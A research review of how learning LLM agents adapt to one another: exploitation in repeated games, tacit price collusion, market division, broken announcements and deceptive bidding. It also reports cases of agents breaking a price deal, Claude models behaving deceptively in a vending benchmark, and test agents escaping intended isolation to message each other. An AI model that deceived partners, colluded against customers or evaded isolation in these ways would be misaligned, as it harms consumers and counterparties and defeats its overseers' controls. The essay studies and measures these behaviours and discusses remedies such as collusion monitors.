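Two changes to the mixed training led to defection every time. In one, the researchers removed the fixed opponents, so nothing taught the networks to adapt during a game and there was no adaptation to extort. For networks trained with the researchers' own method, they also removed the fixed strategies from the pretraining data, so two things changed at once. In the other, they told each network at the start whether it faced a learner or a fixed strategy, and gave it the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy, so the networks again had no need to work out who they were playing.

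Meulemans and colleagues had earlier found much the same pattern with agents that could observe several games in a row while naive learners updated their weights between games. These agents learned to extort the naive learners, but two agents that had learned extortion began to cooperate when they played each other. A mixed population cooperated, while a population without naive learners kept defecting. In both studies, the more sophisticated agents learned to cooperate only if their training also included partners they could exploit.

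### Where deployed agents differ

An LLM agent that keeps notes but has fixed weights is most like the frozen network in the second step. It adapts to a partner using its record of their past interactions, and an opponent can learn how it adapts. The networks began to cooperate only after both had trained their weights on games against each other. A seller that updates only its notes has the same weakness as the frozen network but doesn't get that training. In principle, it could learn through reflection what the networks learned through training, but neither experiment tested this.

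A buyer that meets the seller once a week would get very little practice at exploiting it. But if the seller runs on a publicly available model, the buyer's owner could train the buyer against private copies of that model, much as the attackers did with KataGo. The copies would lack the seller's instructions and notes, so the resulting tactic might not work on the real seller.

Weis and colleagues expect their finding to carry over to large models, which already adapt to what is in their context and have trained on varied tasks and behaviour. That supports the first step reasonably well, but the later steps also require a reward that depends on how other learners respond. A model trained to write code or please users doesn't get that kind of reward from other agents.

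In the condition where identity information led to defection, the networks received the fixed opponents' exact strategies. Deployed agents often know who their partner is, but that does not put them in the same condition, because a seller that knows a buyer's name still has to work out how the buyer bargains.

ShapeLLM's results apply most directly to an agent whose weights learn from one partner, such as a seller with a separate adapter for each buyer. An agent's notes about one partner are easier to influence than weights trained on many customers. An attacker who can plant false memories in those notes doesn't need to steer the agent's learning through its own moves.

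### Revising a bid to win

An agent can also learn to exploit another that isn't learning. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had LLM agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios, from technical consulting to retail. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bidders' statements, and a separate auditor, which also saw the profiles and counted false claims.

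After losing or winning a bid, the agent reviewed the session, including its competitor's statements, and rewrote its own instructions once. On the neutral path, the researchers gave no guidance on honesty. These are the results for agents whose instructions didn't mention deception:

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | False claims per session before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 3.62 | 3.74 |
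| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 3.02 | 3.42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 3.54 | 3.78 |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 3.46 | 3.92 |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 3.26 | 3.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 3.06 | 3.54 |

All six models won far more often and made more false claims after the revision. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition drives agents towards deception. The agents' reflections give some support for this, as Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns on the neutral path.

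But 84% to 94% of sessions already contained at least one false claim before the agents revised anything. The number of false claims then rose by only 3% to 16%, while win rates grew at least fourfold. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from something other than increased deception, such as seeing what the competitor offered.

The researchers also tried guiding the revision. Gemini still won every bid when told to prioritise honesty. Yet Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session under this instruction, compared with about 3.7 in the neutral condition. Ying and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra rhetorical effort needed to win honestly, but their measure counts deceptive claims. Either the agents didn't follow the instruction or the auditor misclassified strong salesmanship as lying.

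They report that deceptive strategies transfer better than honest ones. When Gemini and Qwen were instructed to deceive, the strategies they developed in one scenario won every bid in nine others. Qwen's honest strategy won 67%, a difference of about three contracts over nine scenarios.

The paper calls deception "evolutionarily stable", meaning that agents using another strategy couldn't displace it, but a single revision can't establish this. The client also never found out whether the winner could do the work, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may miss the effect of long-term reputation. A client that kept notes on failed projects could stop hiring the bidders responsible, which would give bidders a reason to revise toward honesty.

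### Broken announcements over ten rounds

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents do see the consequences. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, heard all the announcements and then chose its real move. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings became part of the next round's prompt.

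How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke them 96.7% of the time in the diner's dilemma, where five people split a restaurant bill equally, but 15.3% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes. Claude never broke an announcement in the lowest-effort game, but broke 61.9% of them in another game.

Most breaches appeared in the private plan beforehand, including more than 90% in the conditions with the most breaches. The one clear exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It had planned only 4.5% of its breaches in that game. The plans are text that the model generated and might not reflect how it made its choice.

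Agents that broke their announcements didn't always hurt the others. Groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off than if they had ordered what they announced.

Some agents became more honest as they saw results. Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round of the diner's dilemma and 6% in the second, then between 12% and 28% in the rest. GPT-5.2 became less honest in the volunteer's dilemma, breaking 10% of its announcements in the first round and more than 33% by the fifth. Shi and colleagues caution that these changes might reflect sensitivity to the prompt instead of strategic learning.

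When groups mixed models, Llama did badly. In the diner's dilemma, ordering the expensive meal gives the person who orders it an extra 5 and adds 1.2 to everyone's share of the bill. Each of the five players earns 3 if all of them order the cheap meal and 2 if all of them order the expensive one. A player who always orders the expensive meal earns at least 2.

| Group | Llama agent's average | Each other agent's average |
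|---|---|---|
| One Llama agent, four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama agent, four Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |

These averages would result if the other four always ordered the expensive meal and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Llama, unlike the other models, seems to have treated announcements of "cheap" as commitments. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

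The gap was there in the first round, so the other agents hadn't learned to exploit Llama. But Llama didn't learn to protect itself either, even though it could see in every round who had broken their word. Like the naive learner facing ShapeLLM, it kept earning less than it could have guaranteed itself.

Learning can make agents more honest without making them more cooperative, as happened when a Claude agent was placed among GPT-5.2 agents. In the first round, both models announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they openly announced the expensive one. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but everyone still earned 2. Shi and colleagues warn against using any of their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

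### Exploitation or cooperation?

The pessimistic reading of this research is that partners can exploit an agent that learns from them. ShapeLLM supports this reading, since the learner lost nearly everything in two of the four games. The optimistic reading is that agents able to shape each other's learning will end up cooperating, as the networks trained by Weis and colleagues did.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different pairings. ShapeLLM paired one shaper with one naive learner and didn't report what two shapers would do. In the network experiments, a new extorter also took more than its share from a frozen partner, and cooperation came only when both sides could extort. The first question about a pair of deployed agents is therefore whether both can look beyond the current meeting and act on what the other will learn. If only one can, exploitation is the more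 likely result wherever their interests conflict.

When the agents' interests don't conflict, as in the stag hunt, one capable shaper may be enough to help both. In matching pennies, mutual shaping can't benefit both players, because one's gain is always the other's loss. The weekly negotiation falls between the two. Both agents want a deal, and two agents that shape each other might learn to stop walking away, but they would still have to divide the 20.

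Differences in learning speed can also change the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners that all played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other. After every step, each learner adjusted its odds of cooperating in whatever direction most improved its reward against the whole group. When all had a learning rate of 0.2, they all ended up defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the group settled on a generous version of tit for tat, which almost always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives about half of all defections.

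In both cases, the learners soon stopped forgiving defections. When some learned more slowly, they kept more of the tendency to reward cooperation from their random starting strategies. This made cooperation worthwhile for the others, and the group started cooperating again. When all learned at the same rate, too few still rewarded cooperation for the group to recover.

None of these learners tried to steer the others, and the slow ones helped the group. So slow learning alone did not make ShapeLLM's shaper exploitative. More likely, the shaper exploited its opponent by choosing moves for their effect across several of the opponent's updates. Groups that mix fast note-takers with slowly retrained models might therefore cooperate more than groups that all learn at one speed, if the slow learners aren't shapers. The finding that slow learners help comes from a mathematical model in which everyone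 plays everyone, and it may not hold for pairs.

A learner can also limit its losses by switching strategies when it earns less than it could guarantee itself. The learner facing ShapeLLM in the prisoner's dilemma averaged 0.10 and could have switched to defecting, which guaranteed it 1. The same rule would cap losses in matching pennies and the diner's dilemma, but it would do little for the seller, whose only guarantee is the zero it earns when there is no deal. If a buyer gradually taught the seller to accept 44, the buyer would take 19 of the 20, and the seller would still earn more than its guarantee every week.

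## Do pricing agents that keep notes learn to avoid competition?

In the weekly negotiation, the buyer wants a low price and the seller wants a high one. Two rival sellers, however, both gain from a high price, at their customers' expense. In a simulated market, simple learning programs can reach such prices without communicating, and economists have now tested note-keeping LLM agents in the same market. Pricing is therefore a good test of whether this known outcome of multi-agent learning also occurs with LLM agents.

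### What two sellers gain by not competing

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost 1 a unit to make. In each period both set a price at the same time, and each customer buys one of the products or neither. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 · e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing.

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
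|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

The first row shows the Nash equilibrium of a single period, which gives the competitive price of 1.47. This price is above cost because customers don't see the products as identical. The monopoly price, 1.92, is what one owner of both firms would charge. In the third row, firm 1 makes its best reply to a rival charging 1.92.

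Undercutting earns firm 1 an extra 7.2 for one period. If firm 2 then starts a price war and both prices stay at 1.47, firm 1 earns 11.5 less in every later period. Keeping the price at 1.92 is therefore better if the chance of another period is above about 39%. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level because each expects undercutting to start a price war, without any agreement or messages between them. Punishing a rival for undercutting, like playing tit for tat, requires a memory of what the rival did.

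### Q-learning and the problem of long training

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices in this market. The programs ended up charging more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other did too, and prices then gradually recovered. The programs started with no knowledge of markets, so they must have learned this behaviour by playing each other.

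Economists still argue about what such results mean. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews studies in which the programs set high prices because they had explored too few alternatives, not because they had learned to coordinate.

Training time was a practical barrier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Calvano's team considered learning complete only when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row. For a shop that changes its price every hour, that final stretch alone would take more than 11 years. LLMs don't need this training because they have already learned a good deal about pricing from text.

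### GPT-4 in the same market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning programs with two GPT-4 agents and ran the market for 300 periods. Their latest revision (August 2026) adds a newer model.

Before setting a price, each agent read both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It also read two files it had written in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. It then rewrote both files, so anything it did not copy was lost. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but did not give them the demand formula or tell them the rival was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

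The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The cautious version ended by saying that agents "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting version encouraged agents to experiment and noted that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. With the undercutting version, agents charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods and earned 28.6 each, which captured a little over half of the possible gain from collusion. With the cautious version, they charged significantly more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

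The cautious agents did not lack information about demand. When the researchers asked new agents whether undercutting usually increases sales, all 20 answers under each version were yes.

When one agent of each kind competed, the cautious agent charged more and earned less than its rival. But it charged less than it did against another cautious agent, so it was responding to its rival as well as to its instructions.

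The researchers tried to lower prices by changing the undercutting version of the instructions to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make a price war less of a deterrent. The average price hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often.

GPT-5.2, tested in 2026 with the cautious instructions, charged 1.79 on average and earned 27.2. That price is about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, but that profit is only 43% of the way. This could happen if some runs overshot the monopoly price or if the two firms charged different prices.

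### Does fear of a price war keep prices high?

The GPT-4 agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues wanted to know whether such sentences affected prices.

The researchers returned to early periods of the finished runs and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They also erased its insights, which might have contradicted the new plan, and had the model set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. In a second set of trials, sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. They erased the insights in both sets, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

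The agents clearly used their notes. The effect was small, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it came from one sentence, and the researchers measured only the next price. If an agent copied a fear from one plan to the next, the effect could be larger over time.

It is less clear whether rivals actually retaliated. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both firms' previous prices. Under the cautious instructions, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of about 0.01 in the other agent's price in the next period, and about half of any change in an agent's own price carried over to the following period.

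In the duopoly example, suppose firm 1 cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period and then restores it. At the estimated rate, firm 2 would lower its price by less than 0.03, and firm 1 would lose about 2.6 in total over the following periods, much less than the 7.2 it gained from the cut. The agents may respond more strongly to large cuts than to the small changes that make up most of the data. If they don't, they were avoiding a price war even though their rivals would barely have lowered their prices in response to a cut.

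### Learned in the market or brought from training?

Q-learning programs have to discover collusion through play, but an LLM has already been trained on text about price wars. Its notes could reflect what it has learned about its rival or just a habit from training.

Fish and colleagues ran the wiping test described earlier only with a single seller. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it kept both files, and in 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period. The notes therefore help an agent learn about demand, but this result doesn't show whether two sellers need them to keep prices high. A wiping test with two sellers would help answer that, though it would also have to hide the record of past prices, which is another form of memory.

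Lee's experiment shows how much depends on the model. Four firms competed for 200 periods, and each agent saw the last 20 periods and carried forward a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. All the agents had the same instructions. These are the results when all four firms used the same model, as a share of the gain from competitive to monopoly profit:

| Model | Share of the possible gain |
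|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano didn't compete either. Its prices never settled and drifted above the monopoly level, where the higher price didn't make up for the lost customers. The differences between models could reflect different default behavior or different abilities to learn.

Lee's mixed markets provide evidence that agents' pricing reflected both existing habits and responses to rivals. Gemini set the highest opening price, before it had any experience to learn from, while Claude opened lower and then followed its rivals' price cuts. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average, although markets with one firm per model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

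Gemini raised prices in these markets but gained less from the higher prices than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. This looks more like a habit of charging high prices than a strategy of punishing rivals.

However, habit alone probably isn't enough. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves when they set a price every period after reading raw histories that included their rivals' prices. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they instead read summaries of their own profits and periodically chose the probability of charging each price. The two setups differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing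 rivals' prices.

Most likely, the agents' opening prices and general tendency to avoid price wars come from training, and the agents then adjust their prices based on experience in the market. None of these experiments included the freezing test described earlier, so they don't establish co-adaptation in the strict sense.

### Dividing the market between two sellers

Firms can also avoid competition by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) studied two firms that could each produce two goods. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity produced. In the main setting, each firm could make one of the goods for 40 a unit and the other for 50.

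If both firms compete in both markets, the equilibrium price is 63.3 and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper good, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. A firm could then re-enter the other market with 20 units and earn an extra 200 for one round. But if this led both firms to compete in both markets again, it would earn 356 less in each later round.

The agents played 50 rounds. They could see a record of the previous 15 rounds and kept the same kind of plans and insights files. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, reported in a revised version of the paper, the firms divided the two markets completely. Consumer surplus, the amount customers gain from buying, was 73% of its level under competition. The profit-maximising division would have reduced it to 67%.

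Lin and colleagues report that firms never re-entered a market they had left, and interpret this as an implicit understanding that re-entry would bring retaliation. One GPT-4.1 agent did write a note to watch for "sudden retaliation", but in another run a Claude agent argued in its notes for re-entering a market it had left.

The firms had reasons to specialise other than collusion. The instructions suggested that making none of a product could be justified, especially when its costs were high, and a firm with a cost disadvantage in a good has reason to produce less of it anyway. But the firms still divided the markets in the run where the costs were 49 and 50, and such a small cost difference can't explain much of that division.

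In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and far more runs. Across six pairings, three of them between models from different companies, they found severe collusion in 50% of 90 runs. Market division therefore also occurs with newer models, but it is not inevitable.

### When the sellers differ

Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion survives differences between sellers. Their agents used a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 and could read their previous pricing strategy and up to 100 past rounds. A patient agent's instructions valued the next period's profit at 95% of the current period's, while a short-sighted agent cared only about the current period. These are averages over ten runs in the two-firm market:

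| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a frozen Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agents, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

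The prices in the two Q-learning rows are the lower of the two firms' final prices, because those pairs never settled within 1,000 periods.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that the difference in patience itself disrupts coordination. But the mixed pair's 10% is almost exactly halfway between the result for two patient agents and the result for two short-sighted ones, so the price may be lower simply because one agent is patient instead of two.

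The result for unequal information fits the theory better. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't punish a price cut. In a typical run, the less-informed agent kept charging 1.60 while the better-informed one charged 1.55.

The researchers also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion. Average prices were 2.00 with three sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five, and the researchers compare all three with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The demand formula gives 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, so the agents charged 46%, 23% and 15% more than the competitive price. Four sellers were therefore about as far above their competitive price as two sellers were above theirs. Five sellers never reached a stable price.

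In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, and a patient agent paired with a short-sighted one averaged 2.00. If both firms charge 2.31, each earns only 23.9, barely more than under competition, whereas at 2.00 each earns 33.3. The difference in patience therefore lowered prices but probably raised the sellers' profits.

### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment and then tried three remedies. The first was a warning to the agents that the market was monitored. The second was a penalty that reduced their reported profits when prices stayed above the competitive level. The third was an added seller that set random prices around 1.47, which lowered the competitive price for the two LLM agents to about 1.38.

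The number in brackets is a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

| Remedy | Cautious instructions | Undercutting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (0.57) | 1.40 (−0.17) |
| Warning | 1.58 (0.24) | 1.45 (−0.04) |
| Penalty | 1.51 (0.08) | 1.43 (−0.09) |
| Random seller | 1.33 (−0.37) | 1.29 (−0.57) |

Without a remedy, only the cautious instructions led to prices above the competitive level. In Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 experiment, both versions did.

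The penalty also provides evidence that agents learn during play. Garra didn't tell them about it, and a search of their plans found no clear sign that they had noticed it. The price under the cautious instructions still fell from 1.73 to 1.51, so the agents must have been responding to the profits they saw. But they were learning about payoffs, which is easier than learning how a rival will react. With only seven runs per condition, Garra calls the estimates exploratory.

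Results differ on how well it works just to tell agents not to collude. Garra's warning removed part of the excess. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement, but a separate program that detected signs of coordination and imposed sanctions cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. At that price each firm earns about 2 per period instead of the 22 it would earn under competition, so few firms would choose to give that instruction.

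### Evidence from real markets

No field study in this literature shows LLM agents with persistent notes learning to keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues say that firms began using LLMs for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

Lee cites field evidence on older pricing software. In a study of German petrol stations, margins rose after both firms in a local duopoly adopted such software, but not when only one did, as would be expected if the programs were responding to each other. Lee also cites work on Amazon that found repricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion, and *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) adds research on US rental housing.

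Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found markups grew faster at firms using AI for pricing. But firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, and more accurate demand estimates could also raise markups without any change in how rivals behave.

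## Are deployed agents co-adapting already, and how could anyone tell?

The sellers in the pricing experiments met the same rivals for hundreds of periods and kept notes throughout. Few LLM agents outside the laboratory have such prolonged contact with the same agents. The published evidence does not show that any two deployed agents with separate owners are changing in response to each other's learning. Either few deployed systems meet the conditions for it, or nobody has run a test that would reveal it.

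For agents to co-adapt, each must undergo lasting changes in its memory or weights, recognise its counterpart, and receive feedback that depends on that counterpart. They must also meet repeatedly and learn at roughly comparable speeds. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 meet some of these conditions.

### A real market that lasted a week

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and the answers became the instructions for that employee's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents listed goods, bargained and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals totalling just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

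The agents posted under their owners' names, so they could recognise each other, and each price depended on the other agent too. But they had little chance to learn about particular partners. If the 186 deals had been spread at random across the 2,346 possible pairs, only about seven would have been between agents that had already dealt with each other. The market also closed after a week.

Anthropic ran four independent copies of the market and used one to decide who got what. In two of the copies, it randomly assigned each agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents earned $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The median price in the market was $12.

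However, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic controlled for higher asking prices. A stored note reaches the model much as an instruction does, so a general lesson such as "hold firm" might also change little. A note that a particular buyer claimed a limit of 50 and then paid 58 could matter more, because it gives the model information it would otherwise lack.

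### Competing vending machines

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic also had Claude run a small shop in its office. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment evolved into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. These businesses may last long enough for an agent to learn from its customers, but the customers are people, so this would not be co-adaptation among agents.

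A simulated version, Vending-Bench Arena, has LLM agents on both sides. It extends a benchmark by the testing company Andon Labs in which a single agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In the Arena, each agent has its own machine and can undercut the others or make deals with them (AI Engineer, 2026). The page *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on its Mythos Preview model, quotes a prompt that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Under that prompt, an agent has to consider its rivals' profits as well as its own.

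TechFeed reports that, in a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15. All three agents were buying them for $1.50. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

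The cut cost Sol one cent per bottle. If the three machines had been sharing customers equally and every customer then switched to the cheapest one, Sol's profit per customer in the market would have risen from about 22 cents to 64. Sol could see this without having learned anything about its rivals. Co-adaptation could begin afterwards, if the others recorded the broken promise and stopped believing Sol, and Sol then had to find a new tactic.

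A simulated year gives the agents plenty of time to adapt to one another, and they can all learn at similar speeds. But the benchmark scores each run separately, so it doesn't measure whether what an agent learns about a rival in one run helps it in the next. This would matter less for an agent that ran a real business for years without a restart, since lessons that lasted the whole run would also last for its whole relationship with a rival.

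Final balances are a poor guide to learning. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182, in its account of the competition, but according to TechFeed, that was the model's average over five solo runs. The lower figure from the Arena may show how much competition reduced Opus 5's balance, but not whether any agent adapted to another.

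Differences between Claude releases in this benchmark can also look like adaptation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved deceptively, that Opus 4.8 improved, and that Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier behaviour. A business that bargained with each new Claude model would have seen its partner become more honest and then less honest. Andon Labs links such behaviour to what a model's training rewards.

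### Agents that meet again and again

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) comes closest to a field test of whether agents change through contact with one another. It tracked agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to measure how the meaning of their posts shifted over time, whether they wrote more of what the community approved of, and whether two agents became more alike after direct contact.

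None of these effects was substantial. The most active agents changed even less than the others. The study calls this "interaction without influence" and suggests that the underlying model or the initial prompt determines what an agent writes.

This is evidence against co-adaptation on Moltbook, though the study measured what agents wrote about, not how well they pursued a goal. An agent could learn which accounts to distrust without changing its usual topics. The test of direct contact also looked for agents becoming more alike, but adapting to another agent can make them less alike, as when a player learns to answer rock with paper. An agent also loses little by ignoring the community's approval unless its owner has told it to seek approval.

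The agents in the AI Village have more reason to change, because they come from different developers, keep memory files and work alongside each other. AI Digest describes a day when many of them reorganised their memories. Claude Opus 4.7 split its principles into seven rules that it reads every session and a longer file of past failures that it reads when needed. To block duplicate messages, GPT-5.5 wrote a script that requires a short note before each message. The agents also settled on a shared format for indexing their memories, so each could find what the others had stored.

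Of all these systems, the AI Village comes closest to meeting the conditions. The agents can recognise their partners, meet them repeatedly and write lasting notes at similar speeds. They also have a common interest in a shared index, as the agents in the letter game had in choosing the same letter. But one agent could have proposed the format and the rest copied it, in which case the influence went only one way. Showing a closed loop would require evidence that the first agent later changed its own practice because of how the others used the format.

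### Seventy thousand messages in one run

In July 2026, many of the agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board.

The board served as a shared memory for about five days, because new agents could read what others had found. But one developer had launched all the agents for the same set of experiments, and many of them shared an aim. Each agent stopped taking part when its run ended. A message on the board changed what other agents observed, much as a counter-offer does within a single negotiation. For independent learners to adapt to each other over time, agents with separate owners would have to carry lessons from one encounter to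 the next and revise them because the others had changed.

The table compares these systems with Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which updates its weights from live use.

| System | Lasting change | Recognisable counterpart | Feedback depends on it | Repeated encounters | Comparable speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | None beyond the week | Yes | Yes | Few | Nothing to compare |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Until the run ends | By pseudonym | Yes | Yes | Yes |
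| Moltbook | Very little found | By account | Weakly | Yes | Unknown |
| AI Village | Yes, in files | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's test agents | Until the run ended | By chosen name | Yes | For about five days | Yes |
| Composer | Yes, in weights | No, many users at once | Weakly | Yes, with people | Unknown |

Agents that meet every condition could co-adapt, but this doesn't show that they have. Failing a condition is stronger evidence that they haven't, since agents that forget each other, for example, can't keep adapting to each other.

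### Crossing old and new versions

Suppose the seller and the buyer from the weekly negotiation have both kept notes for a year. In January, the seller got 50% of the surplus on average, and in December it still gets 50%. To find out whether anything changed, a researcher can save both agents in January and again in December, then let every version of one bargain with every version of the other. These are the seller's percentages:

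| | Old buyer | New buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Old seller | 50 | 40 |
| New seller | 60 | 50 |

The live record contains only the two scores of 50. The other results show that both agents improved. The seller's learning raises its score by 10 points against either version of the buyer, and the buyer's learning lowers the seller's score by 10 points whichever version of the seller it faces. These changes cancel out, so the live score stayed at 50.

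The table doesn't yet show that the agents learned from each other. Each may have become a better negotiator, for example after a general upgrade. The researcher can check this by testing the new seller against unfamiliar buyers. If it gains 10 points against them too, its improvement isn't specific to this buyer.

The evidence for co-adaptation would be stronger if the old seller still got 50 against the new buyer and the other three figures stayed the same. The buyer's learning would then make no difference against the old seller but would take 10 points from the new one, as we would expect if the buyer had learned only to counter the seller's new tactic. Rerunning the year with one agent frozen, as described at the start, would test that explanation directly.

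The agents must not write new notes during these tests, or the measurement will change them. The researcher also needs many negotiations. If the seller's percentage varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 negotiations per combination give a standard error of about 2.8 points on the difference between two combinations. The whole table would take 400 negotiations, or nearly eight years of weekly meetings, so the researcher has to use copies of the agents in a simulation.

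Project Deal came close to running half of such a test. Because the same people and goods appeared in all four markets, Anthropic could see what happened when only the model changed. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. Comparing an agent using its January notes with the same agent using its December notes would measure learning in the same way.

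The experiment also suggests that owners wouldn't notice such changes without a test. Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them.

### Why a rating can miss a cycle

When agents play the same role, researchers can test versions of one agent against each other. Suppose version 2 beats version 1, version 3 beats version 2, and version 1 beats version 3, each 70% of the time. These are the win rates of the version in each row:

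| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Version 2 | 70% | – | 30% | 50% |
| Version 3 | 30% | 70% | – | 50% |

All three averages are equal, so a rating based on all the games would rank the versions as equally strong. It would correctly show no overall progress, but it would not show that one version has the advantage in every match between them.

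A developer that tests each version only against the previous one would make a different mistake, which is to expect version 3 to beat version 1. On the Elo scale, used in chess, a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 points. Adding two such leads puts version 3 ahead of version 1 by 294 points and predicts that it will win about 84% of their games, but it actually wins 30%. A match of only 20 games would expose the error, because version 3 would win about 6 games instead of the predicted 17 or so.

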